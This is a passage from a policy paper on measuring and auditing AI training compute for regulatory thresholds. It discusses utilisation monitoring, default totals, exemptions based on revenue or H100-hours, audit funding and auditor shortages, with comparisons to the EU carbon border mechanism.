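Free counting tools already exist. Sheinberg and colleagues' open-source monitor records Tensor Core activity and other metrics. It takes ten readings a second and uses about 1% of one processor core and 1.5 GB of storage per server per day. At the 30-second interval suggested earlier for logs, storage would fall to roughly 5 MB. Pedersen and colleagues use the same kind of readings to show researchers their utilisation without needing a formula for the model.

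But these readings are only a rough guide. Pedersen and colleagues describe their measure as a coarse signal, which can show that utilisation is low but not why. A small developer that also has a figure from its training software could report the higher of the two figures, which would still usually be far below the default total.

Tuning software may be the best free way to lower the default total. If training becomes 4.3 times as fast, the hardware-hours and the default total both fall by 77%. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, the search for good settings takes about two hours on average. Tuning saves money even without regulation, and a default of 100% gives developers another reason to do it.

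### Lower factors for small clusters

The evidence does not support a lower default factor for small clusters or old chips, although one would be simple to apply. If the default were 40% for projects with up to eight chips, a team that tuned its training well enough to reach 60% utilization would declare only two thirds of its real compute. Larger developers would also have a reason to split their work into small projects.

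A phase-in is easier to justify. EUROMETAL describes draft rules for the EU's carbon border mechanism that allow heavy use of default values in the first years, followed by a move to actual emissions. An AI authority could similarly accept unaudited logs at first, with a margin of perhaps 15% instead of the 5% assumed earlier for audited ones. This helps every developer without assuming that small ones have low utilisation, and the authority could withdraw the option once there are enough auditors.

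### Revenue cut-offs and other exemptions

New York's RAISE Act goes further and exempts developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less from duties such as publishing a safety framework. The cut-off is easy to check and spares firms that have no compliance staff, but it is very high for a rule about small companies. Under the size standard in the Commerce Department's proposal, a computing services firm counts as small if its revenue is at most $47 million.

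A revenue cut-off is also a poor guide to who can train a large model. Training a model with a default total of 10^26 FLOP costs around $77–110 million in rented H100s, which a new company with hardly any revenue can pay from investors' money. Beam, Reflection's first open-weight model, has a default total not far below that level. Exempting such a company from a duty to publish documents may be acceptable, but a prohibition should have no revenue cut-off, because the danger from a model does not depend on its developer's sales.

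The separate cost threshold that Casper and colleagues propose has a different weakness, because the price of an H100-hour changes quickly. The price under one-year contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. A fixed dollar threshold would therefore have covered 28% fewer H100-hours after five months. Small developers would also reach it with fewer hours, because they often pay on-demand rates while large developers negotiate long contracts.

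An exemption based on hardware-hours would work better. The carbon border mechanism has a comparable rule for most goods, which SCS Global Services says generally exempts importers who bring in less than 50 tonnes a year in total. The EU previously exempted individual consignments worth less than €150, which gave importers a reason to split their shipments.

For a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the authority could exempt any developer that uses fewer than 281,000 H100-hours a year across all its projects, or half as many if it trains in 8-bit. Such a developer would need at least ten years to reach the threshold, even if it spent all its compute on one model. The exemption should not cover anyone who builds on a model that is already close to the threshold. At a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, the same rule would be almost useless because it would allow only 281 H100-hours a year, which 16 H100s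 would use up in 18 hours.

Developers above the exemption could share the cost of audits through a central fund like the one in the Gujarat experiment. A 0.1% levy on the hardware cost of one 10^26 FLOP project would raise at least $77,000, enough for two of the outside audits priced above.

### Countries with few auditors

A developer may keep excellent logs but have nobody to audit them. The carbon border mechanism had this problem as soon as verified data began to matter. SCS Global Services says it was among the first organisations in Europe to have an accreditation application accepted, yet it expected full accreditation only by the end of 2026. Importers must submit their first annual declarations by 30 September 2027, so factories in many countries may compete for a small number of verifiers.

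Firms stay on defaults partly because auditors are scarce, but also because some cannot get the data they need. More than half of importers still used default values in the third quarter of 2024, before independent verification became compulsory. Many buy through traders and do not know which factory made their goods. Training more auditors would not help a developer that rents chips through several intermediaries and cannot find out what type they were.

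For compute, the shortage should be easier to work around. About two thirds of the time spent on a carbon border verification already goes to reviewing documents remotely, and training records are digital from the start. Only the chip inventory clearly needs a site visit. A developer that rents chips abroad could have the data centre certified locally while an auditor elsewhere reviews the logs.

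If no accredited auditor is available within the deadline, the authority should not automatically apply the default total. It could provisionally accept the calculated total, with its 30% margin, as long as the developer keeps its logs and saved copies of the model for a later audit. Under a treaty, the international body could send its own auditors. Without such measures, a country with few auditors would in effect have a lower limit than its neighbours, and for a team at 15% utilisation that limit could be less than a sixth of the official one.
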